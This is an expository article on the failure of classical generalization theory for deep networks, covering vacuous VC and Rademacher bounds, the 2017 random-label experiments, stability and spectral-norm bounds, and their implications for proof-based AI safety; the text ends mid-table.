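# The Failure of Deep-Learning Generalization Theory and Distrust of Theory-First AI Safety

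## What does a generalization bound promise, and when is it vacuous?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics concerned with learning from examples. Its main question is when a program that does well on the examples it learned from will also do well on new ones. The theory gave serviceable answers for the small models of the 1990s, but not for deep neural networks, the much larger models behind today's AI systems. These networks did well on new data, and the standard theorems gave no reason to expect it. Some AI researchers drew a lesson about safety from this. They argued that if mathematics could not explain so basic a fact about neural networks, then work on AI safety should not wait for a theory of them or count on proofs. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what exactly failed, so this section begins with what the theorems were supposed to guarantee.

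### Training error and true error

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "no cat". A neural network is such a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers so that the network makes fewer mistakes on a collection of examples that people have labelled.

The network's training error is the share of those examples that it gets wrong once training is finished. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call the difference between the two the generalization gap. True error therefore equals training error plus the gap, an identity they describe as "tautological, yet important". Training error can be measured directly, and is often zero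 for large networks, so the gap is the only unknown. A generalization bound is a theorem that, with high probability, puts an upper limit on the gap.

"With high probability" refers to the random draw of the training examples. A sample can be very unrepresentative by chance, so the bound has to allow a small probability of failure, written δ and often set at 5%.

The theorems' only assumption about the data is that the training examples and the new examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. That distribution can be anything. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present this as a kind of trade, in which the shared source of old and new examples makes up for knowing nothing about that source. The assumption fails if a hospital trains a network on images from its own scanner and a second hospital uses it with a different machine, because the new images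 come from a different distribution. Researchers call this a distribution shift, and none of the classical bounds covers it.

### From one function to a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data and then tries it on n examples. Each trial is like the toss of a biased coin, and the share of mistakes should land near the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, makes this exact. The chance that the gap exceeds some amount t is small:

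P(gap > t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, the gap is at most about 0.55 percentage points. This is why it works to test a model on held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in training.

Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied in the same way to the training examples themselves, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, shows. Every function has its own set of misleading samples, on which it looks much better than it is. The inequality guarantees that this set is small for each function taken separately. But training picks the function after the sample has arrived, and picks one that looks good on it. The inequality does not rule out that every sample is misleading for the function that training produces from it. In the extreme case, a program that memorizes its training labels and guesses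 on everything else has zero training error but does no better than a coin toss on new examples.

The classical way around this is to prove a result that covers every function the learning method could output. The set of these functions is called the hypothesis class, written H. Uniform convergence means that, on most samples, training error and true error are close for every function in H at once. They are then close for whichever function training selects, regardless of how it is selected. Most of classical generalization theory consists of ways to establish uniform convergence.

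For a finite class the proof takes a few lines. By Hoeffding's inequality, each function has a chance of at most e^(−2nt²) of showing a gap larger than t. The chance that at least one of the |H| functions does so is no more than the sum of the separate chances, |H| · e^(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

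gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

(Hardt and Recht print n where their own derivation gives 2n, which is looser but also true.)

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, the bound grows slowly as candidates are added. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, the gap is at most one percentage point for a choice among a thousand functions and about 1.3 points for a choice among a million. Neural networks choose among far too many functions for the bound to stay this small.

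### A million parameters and 50,000 examples

In *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, Sutherland (2025) points out that every hypothesis class used in practice is finite because computers have finite memory. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, means choosing the function with the lowest training error.) The finite-class bound therefore applies to real networks without modification.

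Take a network with one million parameters of 32 bits each. It occupies 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks, and ln|H| is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. Let the training set hold 50,000 examples, which makes the denominator 100,000. The term ln(1/δ) is about 3 and makes no visible difference. Then

gap ≤ √(22,200,000 / 100,000) ≈ √222 ≈ 15

The theorem holds for this network, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 15, and no error rate can exceed 1. A bound is vacuous if it permits an error no better than guessing, which can happen even when the bound is below 1. With ten equally common labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 0.9 on the true error is vacuous.

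Actual networks of this size have much smaller generalization gaps than the formula allows. Hardt and Recht report on an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images in ten categories. It labelled every training image correctly and 86% to 89% of new images, depending on the training settings, so the gap was between 0.11 and 0.14. At 32 bits per parameter, the finite-class formula gives an upper bound of 19 on that gap.

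Tightening the bound with more data would take an enormous number of examples. For the million-parameter network, the bound drops below 1 at about 11 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 1.1 billion. With 50,000 examples, a bound of 0.1 is possible only if the network has at most 44 parameters. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte image network, which is small by current standards. The theorem requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with 50% probability, that training finds a network within 20 percentage points of the best one in the class.

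The bound is loose partly because it adds up every function's chance of failure separately. Sutherland gives the example of changing a single parameter by 0.00001. The resulting function is practically the same and makes practically the same mistakes, but its chance of failure is added to the sum again. The bound is also loose because the class contains every possible setting of the 32 million bits, including vast numbers that no training run would ever reach.

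Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents a version of the theorem that does not have to treat all functions equally. Each function h has a weight P(h), fixed before the data arrive, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. This gives the formula above when the weights are equal, but unequal weights can give a much smaller bound for functions with more weight, such as networks that compress to a small file. Wilson argues that the best-known classical measures do not explain deep learning but that this weighted kind of bound, which is decades old, does. If that is right, it is too broad to say that learning theory failed.

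A held-out test can measure a network's performance on new data to within half a point, but Nagarajan argues that people want bounds for different purposes. One is to predict performance, where a held-out test is hard to beat, although it uses up labelled data. Another is to guide the design of better training methods. A third is to explain why the network generalizes, which a held-out test cannot do because it shows only that the network does well on unseen data. In Nagarajan's view, an explanatory bound need not even be numerically small, provided that it rises and falls with the real gap. The finite-class bound does badly by this standard too, because it grows with every added parameter, whereas the evidence that Hardt and Recht review suggests that larger models tend to do better on new data.

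### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Mathematicians usually treat the parameters as real numbers rather than strings of bits. The class is then infinite, so ln|H| is useless. Two other measures of class size became the standard replacements.

The older one is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Two functions that give the same labels to every example in a sample are equivalent on that sample, so the relevant count is the number of different label patterns the class can produce. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. If three points do not lie in a row, a line can separate any of them from the rest, but no set of four points allows every pattern. For example, a line cannot separate two opposite corners of a square from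 the other two.

Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension d, the number of patterns stops doubling with each new example and grows only like a power of n. Its logarithm is then roughly d ln n, and this takes over the role of ln|H|. In the form that Hardt and Recht give,

gap ≤ √( (d ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

This makes little difference for neural networks. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that the VC dimension of networks of simple on-off units is close to the number of weights. With d at one million and n at 50,000, the bound is 14.7, almost the same as the bound from counting bits. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, state more generally that such bounds need about as many training examples as the network has parameters before they fall below 1. An overparameterized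 network has more parameters than training examples, so these bounds are vacuous for it.

Rademacher complexity is a measure of how well the class can match pure noise on a given set of inputs. Toss a coin for each of the n inputs and record +1 or −1 as σᵢ. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the tosses, note the degree of agreement, and average over many rounds of tossing:

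R(H) = average over σ of the maximum over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

For classifiers that answer +1 or −1, a class with a single function scores 0, because noise agrees with it only by accident. A class that can reproduce any pattern whatever scores 1. If R(H) is also averaged over possible samples, the bound for two labels is

gap ≤ R(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

so a score of 1 makes it vacuous at once.

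Rademacher complexity can give much tighter bounds than the VC dimension because it is calculated from the actual inputs. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), it yields non-vacuous bounds for support vector machines and related methods, which were among the leading classifiers before deep learning, but its bounds for deep networks remain too loose. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), a survey, also finds that Rademacher bounds are typically vacuous for overparameterized networks. This is because many large networks can fit random labels perfectly, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) found, so their Rademacher complexity is close to 1.

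### Worst cases, and why they were tolerable in the 1990s

A VC bound holds for every distribution of data, so it has to be large enough for the worst of them, including distributions in which the correct labels follow a rule that the network can express but has almost no chance of finding from few examples. Baum and Haussler proved that such distributions exist for networks with one hidden layer of on-off units. For these networks, any learning method that uses far fewer examples than there are weights will fail a fixed fraction of the time on some distribution. Bartlett (1996) pointed out in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* that if a method uses only the proportion of training examples it gets wrong, then for some distributions nobody can improve the VC term by more than logarithmic factors.

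The VC bound is nearly tight for worst-case data, so a cleverer proof would not shrink it much. Photographs and sentences are not worst-case data, but the theorem contains no information about how they differ from it. Rademacher complexity avoids part of this problem because it depends on the real inputs. However, it still takes the maximum over every function in the class, including functions that training on real labels would never produce.

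The pessimism did limited harm with small networks, partly because nobody took the numbers literally. Baum and Haussler's theorem covers a network with W weights and N units that misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of its training examples. If there are at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) of those examples, the network will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. For 1,000 weights, 20 units and a target of 90% accuracy, this comes to about 2.8 million examples. Baum and Haussler regarded the constant 32 as certainly too high. Dropping it and the logarithm leaves W/ε, which is ten examples per weight at this accuracy, or 10,000 in total. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested that rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler wrote that it "appears to work fairly well in practice".

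The theory, then, gave practitioners less a guarantee than a rule of thumb that the data should grow in proportion to the number of weights. That was sensible advice for a network of a thousand weights. It also agreed with the habits of the time, which Nagarajan lists as keeping the model small, penalizing large weights, and stopping before the network fits its training data perfectly.

The problem with counting parameters was known about twenty years before deep learning made it hard to ignore. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, recalls that renewed interest in the 1990s led to many VC bounds for deep networks, and that objections quickly followed. Telgarsky writes that treating every network of a given architecture as the hypothesis class "can often seem loose or insensitive to data". In 1996, Bartlett noted that neural networks often succeeded with far fewer training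 examples than weights, and proposed measuring the size of the weights instead of counting them.

### Theory-first and proof-based safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Theory-first AI safety research seeks a mathematical understanding of AI systems before anyone relies on them, whether or not it aims at proofs. A proof-based safety program is a theory-first program that aims to produce a proof, or a proved probability bound, about how a system will behave. Guaranteed safe AI, a program set out in 2024, is one example. Research into why training settles on one function rather than another is also theory-first, but it may not be intended to certify anything. A generalization bound is itself a proved probability bound about a system's behaviour, so a vacuous bound can be compared directly with what proof-based programs aim to produce. Connecting it to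 theory-first research as a whole needs a further argument.

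## What did the random-label experiments of 2017 show?

A vacuous bound may only mean that theorists defined the hypothesis class too broadly. If training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class, a better description of that part would give a useful bound. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals, working at Google and DeepMind, tested this possibility with an experiment that needed no new mathematics. Their paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, won one of three best paper awards at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

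### Training on meaningless labels

The researchers took a standard collection of labelled images and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the list of categories, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Nothing in an image helps to predict its random label, so a network can get the training labels right only by memorizing them, and it can do no better than chance on new images. The researchers trained the same networks with the same settings on both the true and the random labels. They had expected training on the random labels to fail or slow down greatly.

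Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known designs for image recognition, and two multilayer perceptrons, which are plainer networks with no built-in provision for images. Each had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. The table gives the percentage of images each network labelled correctly without regularization, the techniques meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

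| Network | Parameters | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
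| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training.)

Every network memorized the random labels almost perfectly but scored only about 10% on new images, the same as guessing. For Inception, the generalization gap grew from 14 percentage points to 90, although only the labels had changed. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and the researchers did not have to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new data.

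The researchers also trained networks with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. A network trained with half of its labels corrupted therefore memorized the wrong labels and still learned something from the rest.

The researchers also kept the original labels and altered the images instead. In one version they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, which preserves the information but separates neighbouring pixels. In another they scrambled each image differently, and in a third they replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted all of these as well, and they began to fit the noise sooner than they began to fit real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that two noise images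 differ more than two photographs of dogs do, so it is easier to give them different labels.

CIFAR-10 is small, so the team repeated the random-label test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 0.11% on new ones, where chance is 0.1%. The researchers had not tuned any settings for the random labels, and thought some tuning would probably have brought the training accuracy to 100%.

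### Regularization switched on and off

Under classical theory, a network large enough to memorize anything should be expected to generalize only if something restrains it. Practitioners did use restraints. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout turns off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as shifted crops. If these techniques explained why networks generalize, networks should generalize poorly without them and be unable to memorize random labels when they are used.

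The first prediction failed on CIFAR-10. Inception labelled 89.05% of new images correctly with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. The choice of network mattered far more, as Inception without any regularization beat the three-layer perceptron with weight decay by 32 percentage points. Regularization had a larger effect on ImageNet, where removing all of it lowered accuracy on new images from 77.84% to 59.80%. That loss is large in practice, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing, so most of the generalization that needed explaining remained without regularization.

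The second prediction failed in most cases too. With weight decay on, Inception and the three-layer perceptron still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the smaller perceptron fitted 99.21%. The ImageNet network fitted 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. Inception also fitted more than 99% of the random labels under data augmentation, although for those runs the team changed a decay setting and trained for longer. Only AlexNet behaved as the classical account predicts. With weight decay, it fitted the true labels perfectly but did not converge on the random ones. The paper concludes that regularization can help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new data. One exception among several networks doesn't overturn that, but it suggests that the strength of the restraint matters.

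### Any labelling with 2n + d weights

The experiments show that training can find weights that fit random labels on two particular data sets. A short theorem in the same paper shows that such weights exist for every data set, even in a much smaller network. For any n different inputs of d numbers each, and any n target values, some choice of weights in a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights reproduces all the targets exactly.

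The hidden units in this network are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The construction has three steps.

1. Pick a list of d weights, a, and use it to turn each input z into a single number, x = a · z. Almost any choice of a gives n different numbers. Sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Give each of the n hidden units a threshold b, placed so that thresholds and examples alternate: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0).
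3. Set the output weights w one at a time. The smallest example exceeds only the first threshold, so only unit 1 responds to it, and w₁ can be chosen to give the right answer. The next example activates units 1 and 2. Since w₁ is now fixed, w₂ makes up the difference. Each further example brings in exactly one new unit, whose weight corrects the output for that example without disturbing the earlier ones.

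The network's parameters are the d weights in the vector a, n thresholds and n output weights, which add up to 2n + d. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, because the researchers cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours. The total is therefore 102,352. Inception has sixteen times as many parameters.

The network in this proof is a lookup table, and nobody would expect it to do well on new images. The proof also doesn't imply that ordinary training would find these weights. The theorem matters because of what it implies about the VC dimension. A network that can produce every labelling of n points has a VC dimension of at least n, so the VC bound for n training examples is above 1. Such a network needs only about two weights per example, plus a few thousand for the input.

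### Why no measure that ignores the labels can work

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and presented the experiment as a test for any proposed explanation of generalization. They recommend calculating the proposed measure for both the natural and the randomized data. If the two values agree, the measure cannot be what separates learning from memorizing.

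If a generalization bound depends on the network's design, the training procedure, the number of examples and even the images, but not on the labels, it has the same value for the Inception run on true labels and the run on random labels. The classical theorems hold for every distribution of data, including photographs with random labels, so the bound must be at least as large as the random-label run's gap of about 0.9. The bound is therefore also vacuous for the run on true labels, where the real gap was 0.14.

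This is a more serious problem than the huge bounds that come from counting parameters. A more careful proof might lower a bound of 15, but no proof can push a bound of this kind below the gap that the random-label run actually had.

Rademacher complexity fails the test especially directly, because its definition almost describes the experiment. Training a network on random labels is a search for the function in the class that best matches a series of coin tosses. R(H) depends on the best match, so whatever match the search finds sets a lower limit on R(H). A network that matches 99% of the tosses has an agreement of 0.98 (0.99 minus 0.01 for the mismatches), and if the class contains a perfect match for practically every series, R(H) is practically 1, its maximum.

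The experiment differs from the definition in two small ways, because the networks chose among ten labels instead of two and R(H) is an average over many random labellings. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* treats the step to two labels as straightforward. Five networks fit 99% or more of 50,000 random labels, so there is little reason to doubt that they would fit other random labellings too. The result also explains why calculating Rademacher complexity from the real inputs did not help, since the inputs were identical in both runs.

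### The stability and norm bounds of 2015

By 2016 theorists had already begun to look beyond the size of the class, and one approach was to study the training procedure. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used a property called uniform stability. A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if exchanging one training example for another never changes the expected loss on any input by more than ε, whatever the data set. (The loss is a numerical score for how bad a prediction is.) Stability limits the generalization gap because training examples and new examples come from the same distribution. Swapping one for the other turns a training example into a new one, and if the swap barely changes the loss, the network must do about equally well on both, so the average gap is at most ε.

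Hardt and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable if it does not run for too long. This is the standard way to train a network, by small corrections based on one or a few examples at a time. Their proof compares two runs on data sets that differ in a single example. The runs are identical until that example first turns up, which usually takes a while, and by then the corrections have become smaller. For neural networks, the bound after T steps on n examples is roughly

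ε ≈ T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

where c sets the size of the steps and β measures how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. They concluded that if the method fits its training data in a reasonable number of steps, "it is guaranteed to generalize".

The random-label experiments are a counterexample to that sentence as it stands, because the networks fitted the labels in a small multiple of the usual time and did not generalize at all. The theorem still holds, because its guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable number of steps. Suppose a network sees 50,000 images 100 times each, one image per step, so that T is 5 million. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives 0.045 if βc is 1 but 21 if βc is 9. Hardt and Recht were also among the five who ran the random-label experiments, and the resulting paper describes the earlier analysis as "rather pessimistic" for neural networks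 because it allows very few passes over the data.

The underlying trouble is that ε has to hold whatever the data set, including one with random labels. A network that has memorized random labels gives the right answer for a training image only because that image was in the training set. If that image is replaced with another, the network can only guess its label. So ε comes out near 0.9 even for a procedure that is very stable on real photographs. Weaker definitions of stability take the labels into account, but the weakest is equivalent to the generalization gap itself, and theorists had found it hard to derive results from it. Work on stability has continued, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) deals with the variant used in the CIFAR-10 runs, in which momentum carries part of each correction over into the next.

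The other approach was to measure the size of the weights instead of counting them, as Bartlett had proposed in 1996. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) shows that its Rademacher complexity is at most αβ/√n if the weight vector has length (norm) at most α and the input vectors have length at most β. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a classifier with a billion small weights can have a better bound than one with a thousand large ones.

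Bartlett's version for networks required units with a limited output range, which ReLUs do not have. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the idea to ReLU networks. For a network with k layers, one of their bounds is

R(H) ≤ √2 · 2^(k−1) · γβ / √n

where γ is the product of the norms of the layers. Again the number of units drops out, but the bound doubles with every added layer even if γ stays the same. They also proved that controlling the total size of the weights cannot avoid an exponential dependence on depth.

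The random-label argument does not rule out bounds of this kind. A network may need larger weights to memorize random labels than to learn true ones, in which case γ would differ between the two runs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* remarks only that such bounds "do not seem to explain" the results, and does not calculate them for the networks in the experiment. Its numerical evidence comes from a linear method applied to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Filtering the images first raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, yet lowered the error on new digits from 1.2% to 0.6%. However, the paper also notes that solutions built to generalize badly have much larger norms than the minimum-norm solution that fits the same data. On this evidence the norm is informative but incomplete, and the paper calls it "only a very small piece of the generalization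 story".

The experiments left open only data-dependent bounds whose value changes with the labels or with the weights that training produces. These include norm bounds and bounds based on how confidently a network classifies its training examples. The paper offered no working bound of this kind, but it did not prove that none could exist.

### How theorists received the paper

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* drew more comments on the conference's public review site than any other submission that year, and commenters disagreed about it. The official summary of the reviews called the paper "definitely groundbreaking work". Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, found its results "completely unsurprising" and wrote that he was shocked that a reviewer thought otherwise.

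Many specialists sided with Dietterich. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora reported that generalization experts at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which hosted a semester on machine learning theory in spring 2017, were unhappy with the paper, especially its title. They objected that researchers had long studied the same issue in simpler models, such as support vector machines, and had developed a theory to account for it. In those models, it is easy to build a classifier that has high Rademacher complexity and still does well on real data. They also said that Behnam Neyshabur and coauthors had already made similar points about neural networks.

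The second objection is largely correct. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size and no regularization. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data perfectly. Adding more units should then have increased the error on new digits, but that error kept falling, even once the network had more parameters than there were training examples. The same happened in a smaller test with 5% random labels. They concluded that the size of a network is not what limits its capacity to overfit, and suspected that the training method itself favours simple solutions. The 2016 paper credits this work and adds deeper networks, a much larger data set and, most importantly, fully random labels. A network can still generalize with 5% noise, so the 2014 experiment is evidence against the number of parameters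 as a measure of capacity but doesn't rule out other measures. Only fully random labels make the gap between training and test error differ as much as possible from the gap in a run on the true labels, while any measure that ignores the labels stays the same for both runs.

The comparison with support vector machines supports the complaint about the title, but not the suggestion that there was nothing left to explain. The paper itself points out that linear models pose the same puzzle. When they have more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data, and gradient descent started from zero picks the one with the smallest norm. For support vector machines, theorists had a replacement for the size of the whole class in the margin, the distance between the training examples and the boundary that separates the categories. In early 2017 they had nothing comparable for deep networks,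 since the available norm bounds grew exponentially with depth. "Rethinking generalization" was therefore a fair description of what deep learning required, but too sweeping if applied to learning theory as a whole, which had met this difficulty before and found a way around it. (Wilson's later view is that there was never a mystery at all.)

Arora thought theorists should welcome the attention, whatever they made of the title. The critics responded during the same semester at the Simons Institute by splitting into groups to look for measures that would pass the test, and within the year they published three papers with new bounds. In a 2021 commentary, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, Arora wrote that the question had "come to animate the theory of deep learning".

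## Why did the repaired bounds fail as well?

After the random-label experiments, theorists turned to bounds that depend on the trained weights, which the experiments had not ruled out. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved one such bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) soon proved a similar one more simply in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Both bounds divide a norm of the trained weights by the margin and by the square root of the number of examples.

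### Margins and spectral norms

A neural network gives every label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. The margin of a training example is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so it measures the network's confidence in the correct label. The size of a margin means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Bartlett and colleagues found that the raw margins of an AlexNet network looked much the same whether it had learned the true CIFAR-10 labels or random ones.

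They therefore compared the margin with how much the network can magnify differences between inputs. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which this can lengthen a vector. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit. If this product is small and the margin is large, an input has to change a lot before its label changes.

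Without constants and logarithms, Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B · R / (γ√n)

Here B is the length of the longest input vector, and R is the product of the spectral norms times a correction factor for the total size of the weights. The threshold γ can be chosen after training. The number of parameters appears only inside a logarithm.

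The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues contains the same product, margin and √n, but also a factor that grows with the number of layers and the number of units in each. They derived it by calculating how much a network's output can change if all its weights shift slightly. They acknowledge that the final version of the other bound is strictly better than theirs.

The new measure passed the random-label test. In the AlexNet runs, the product of spectral norms was larger for random labels than for true ones, and it rose during training along with the generalization gap. Once Bartlett and colleagues divided the margins by R, the random-label margins were clearly smaller than the true-label ones. MNIST, which is easy to learn, had much larger adjusted margins than CIFAR-10. The measure did less well on CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 categories. Its adjusted margins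 were about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks do learn something from CIFAR-100's real labels.

The bounds were still far too large to guarantee anything. Even under the most favourable assumptions about the margin and the spectral norms, Neyshabur and colleagues' bound was smaller than the VC bound only if each layer magnified a limited set of directions much more than the rest. In a network with five layers of 1,024 units, that set is roughly 200 of the 1,024 directions. The bounds could still be useful as explanations if they rose and fell with the real gap, which was the next thing to check.

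### More data, larger bounds

The gap between training and test error should shrink as the training set grows, and a bound that explains the gap should shrink at a similar rate. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on MNIST in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after each example. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

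Test error fell as n^(−0.43), so ten times as much data cut it to 37% of its earlier value. Both bounds grew as n^0.68, or nearly fivefold with the same increase in data. The √n in the denominator alone would have reduced them to about a third, but the norms in the numerator grew about fifteenfold. The product of the spectral norms alone grew roughly in proportion to n. Even the old VC bound falls as 1/√n, because it uses the number of parameters, which does not change when data are added. The repaired bounds replaced that number with norms, which depend on the amount of data.

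The size of the effect depends on how the network is trained. The table shows how test error and the bounds change when the training set becomes ten times larger, as calculated from the exponents Nagarajan and Kolter report.

| Network and training | Test error is multiplied by | Bounds are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one example per step | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| Five layers, 32 examples per step | 0.36 | 0.59 |
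| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Practitioners rarely train on one example per step, and with 32 the bounds fell, though more slowly than the error. The bounds therefore grew only in certain settings, but in all three they failed to shrink as fast as the error. Even with the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, using fewer examples per step slightly reduced the test error but raised the bounds by about a factor of a hundred.

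### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

The MNIST runs varied only a few settings. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) reports a far larger comparison, made at Google, of more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. Its main analysis covers 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Almost all fitted more than 99% of their training data, but their generalization gaps differed widely.

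For every pair of networks, the researchers checked whether the one with the higher value of a measure also had the larger generalization gap. Kendall's rank correlation summarizes the results. It is 1 if the measure orders every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair backwards.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| The real gap, with random errors of about two percentage points added | 0.714 |
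| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 |

(Sharpness is high if small changes to the weights are enough to spoil the fit to the training data. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route through the network.)

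The spectral bound ranked about three in four pairs of networks in the wrong order. When only depth varied, its correlation with the generalization gap was −0.908. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds another spectral norm to the product in the bound. Jiang and colleagues point out that the measure is still informative about the gap, since one could reverse its ranking. That may be useful for prediction, but according to the theory behind the bound, networks with a lower value should generalize better.

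The moderately good result for sharpness is an average, which can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of these measures and looked at each experimental condition separately. Every measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were reliable in 90% of conditions on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. Theorists are still refining norm-based bounds, as in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026).

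### A linear classifier with 10,000 noise dimensions

These experiments show that particular bounds failed, but not whether a better choice of norm would work. Nagarajan and Kolter argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. They constructed a problem in which a classifier generalizes almost perfectly but no standard two-sided bound can prove it. NeurIPS gave their paper an Outstanding New Directions Paper award.

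Their example needs no neural network. In a version with round numbers, each input has one signal coordinate and 10,000 noise coordinates. The signal is about +0.07 if the label is +1 and −0.07 if it is −1. The noise coordinates are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, scaled so that the whole noise vector has a length of about 1. In so many dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost at right angles, so their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is typically about ±0.01.

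The classifier has one weight per coordinate, and all the weights start at zero. Training takes one step on 100 examples, which adds up the inputs after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. The signals reinforce one another and produce a signal weight of about 7, while the noise weights are the sum of 100 unrelated noise vectors. To classify an input, the classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the results, and takes the sign of the total. A positive score in the table means the classifier gives the right label.

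| Input | From the signal | From the input's own noise | From the other noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
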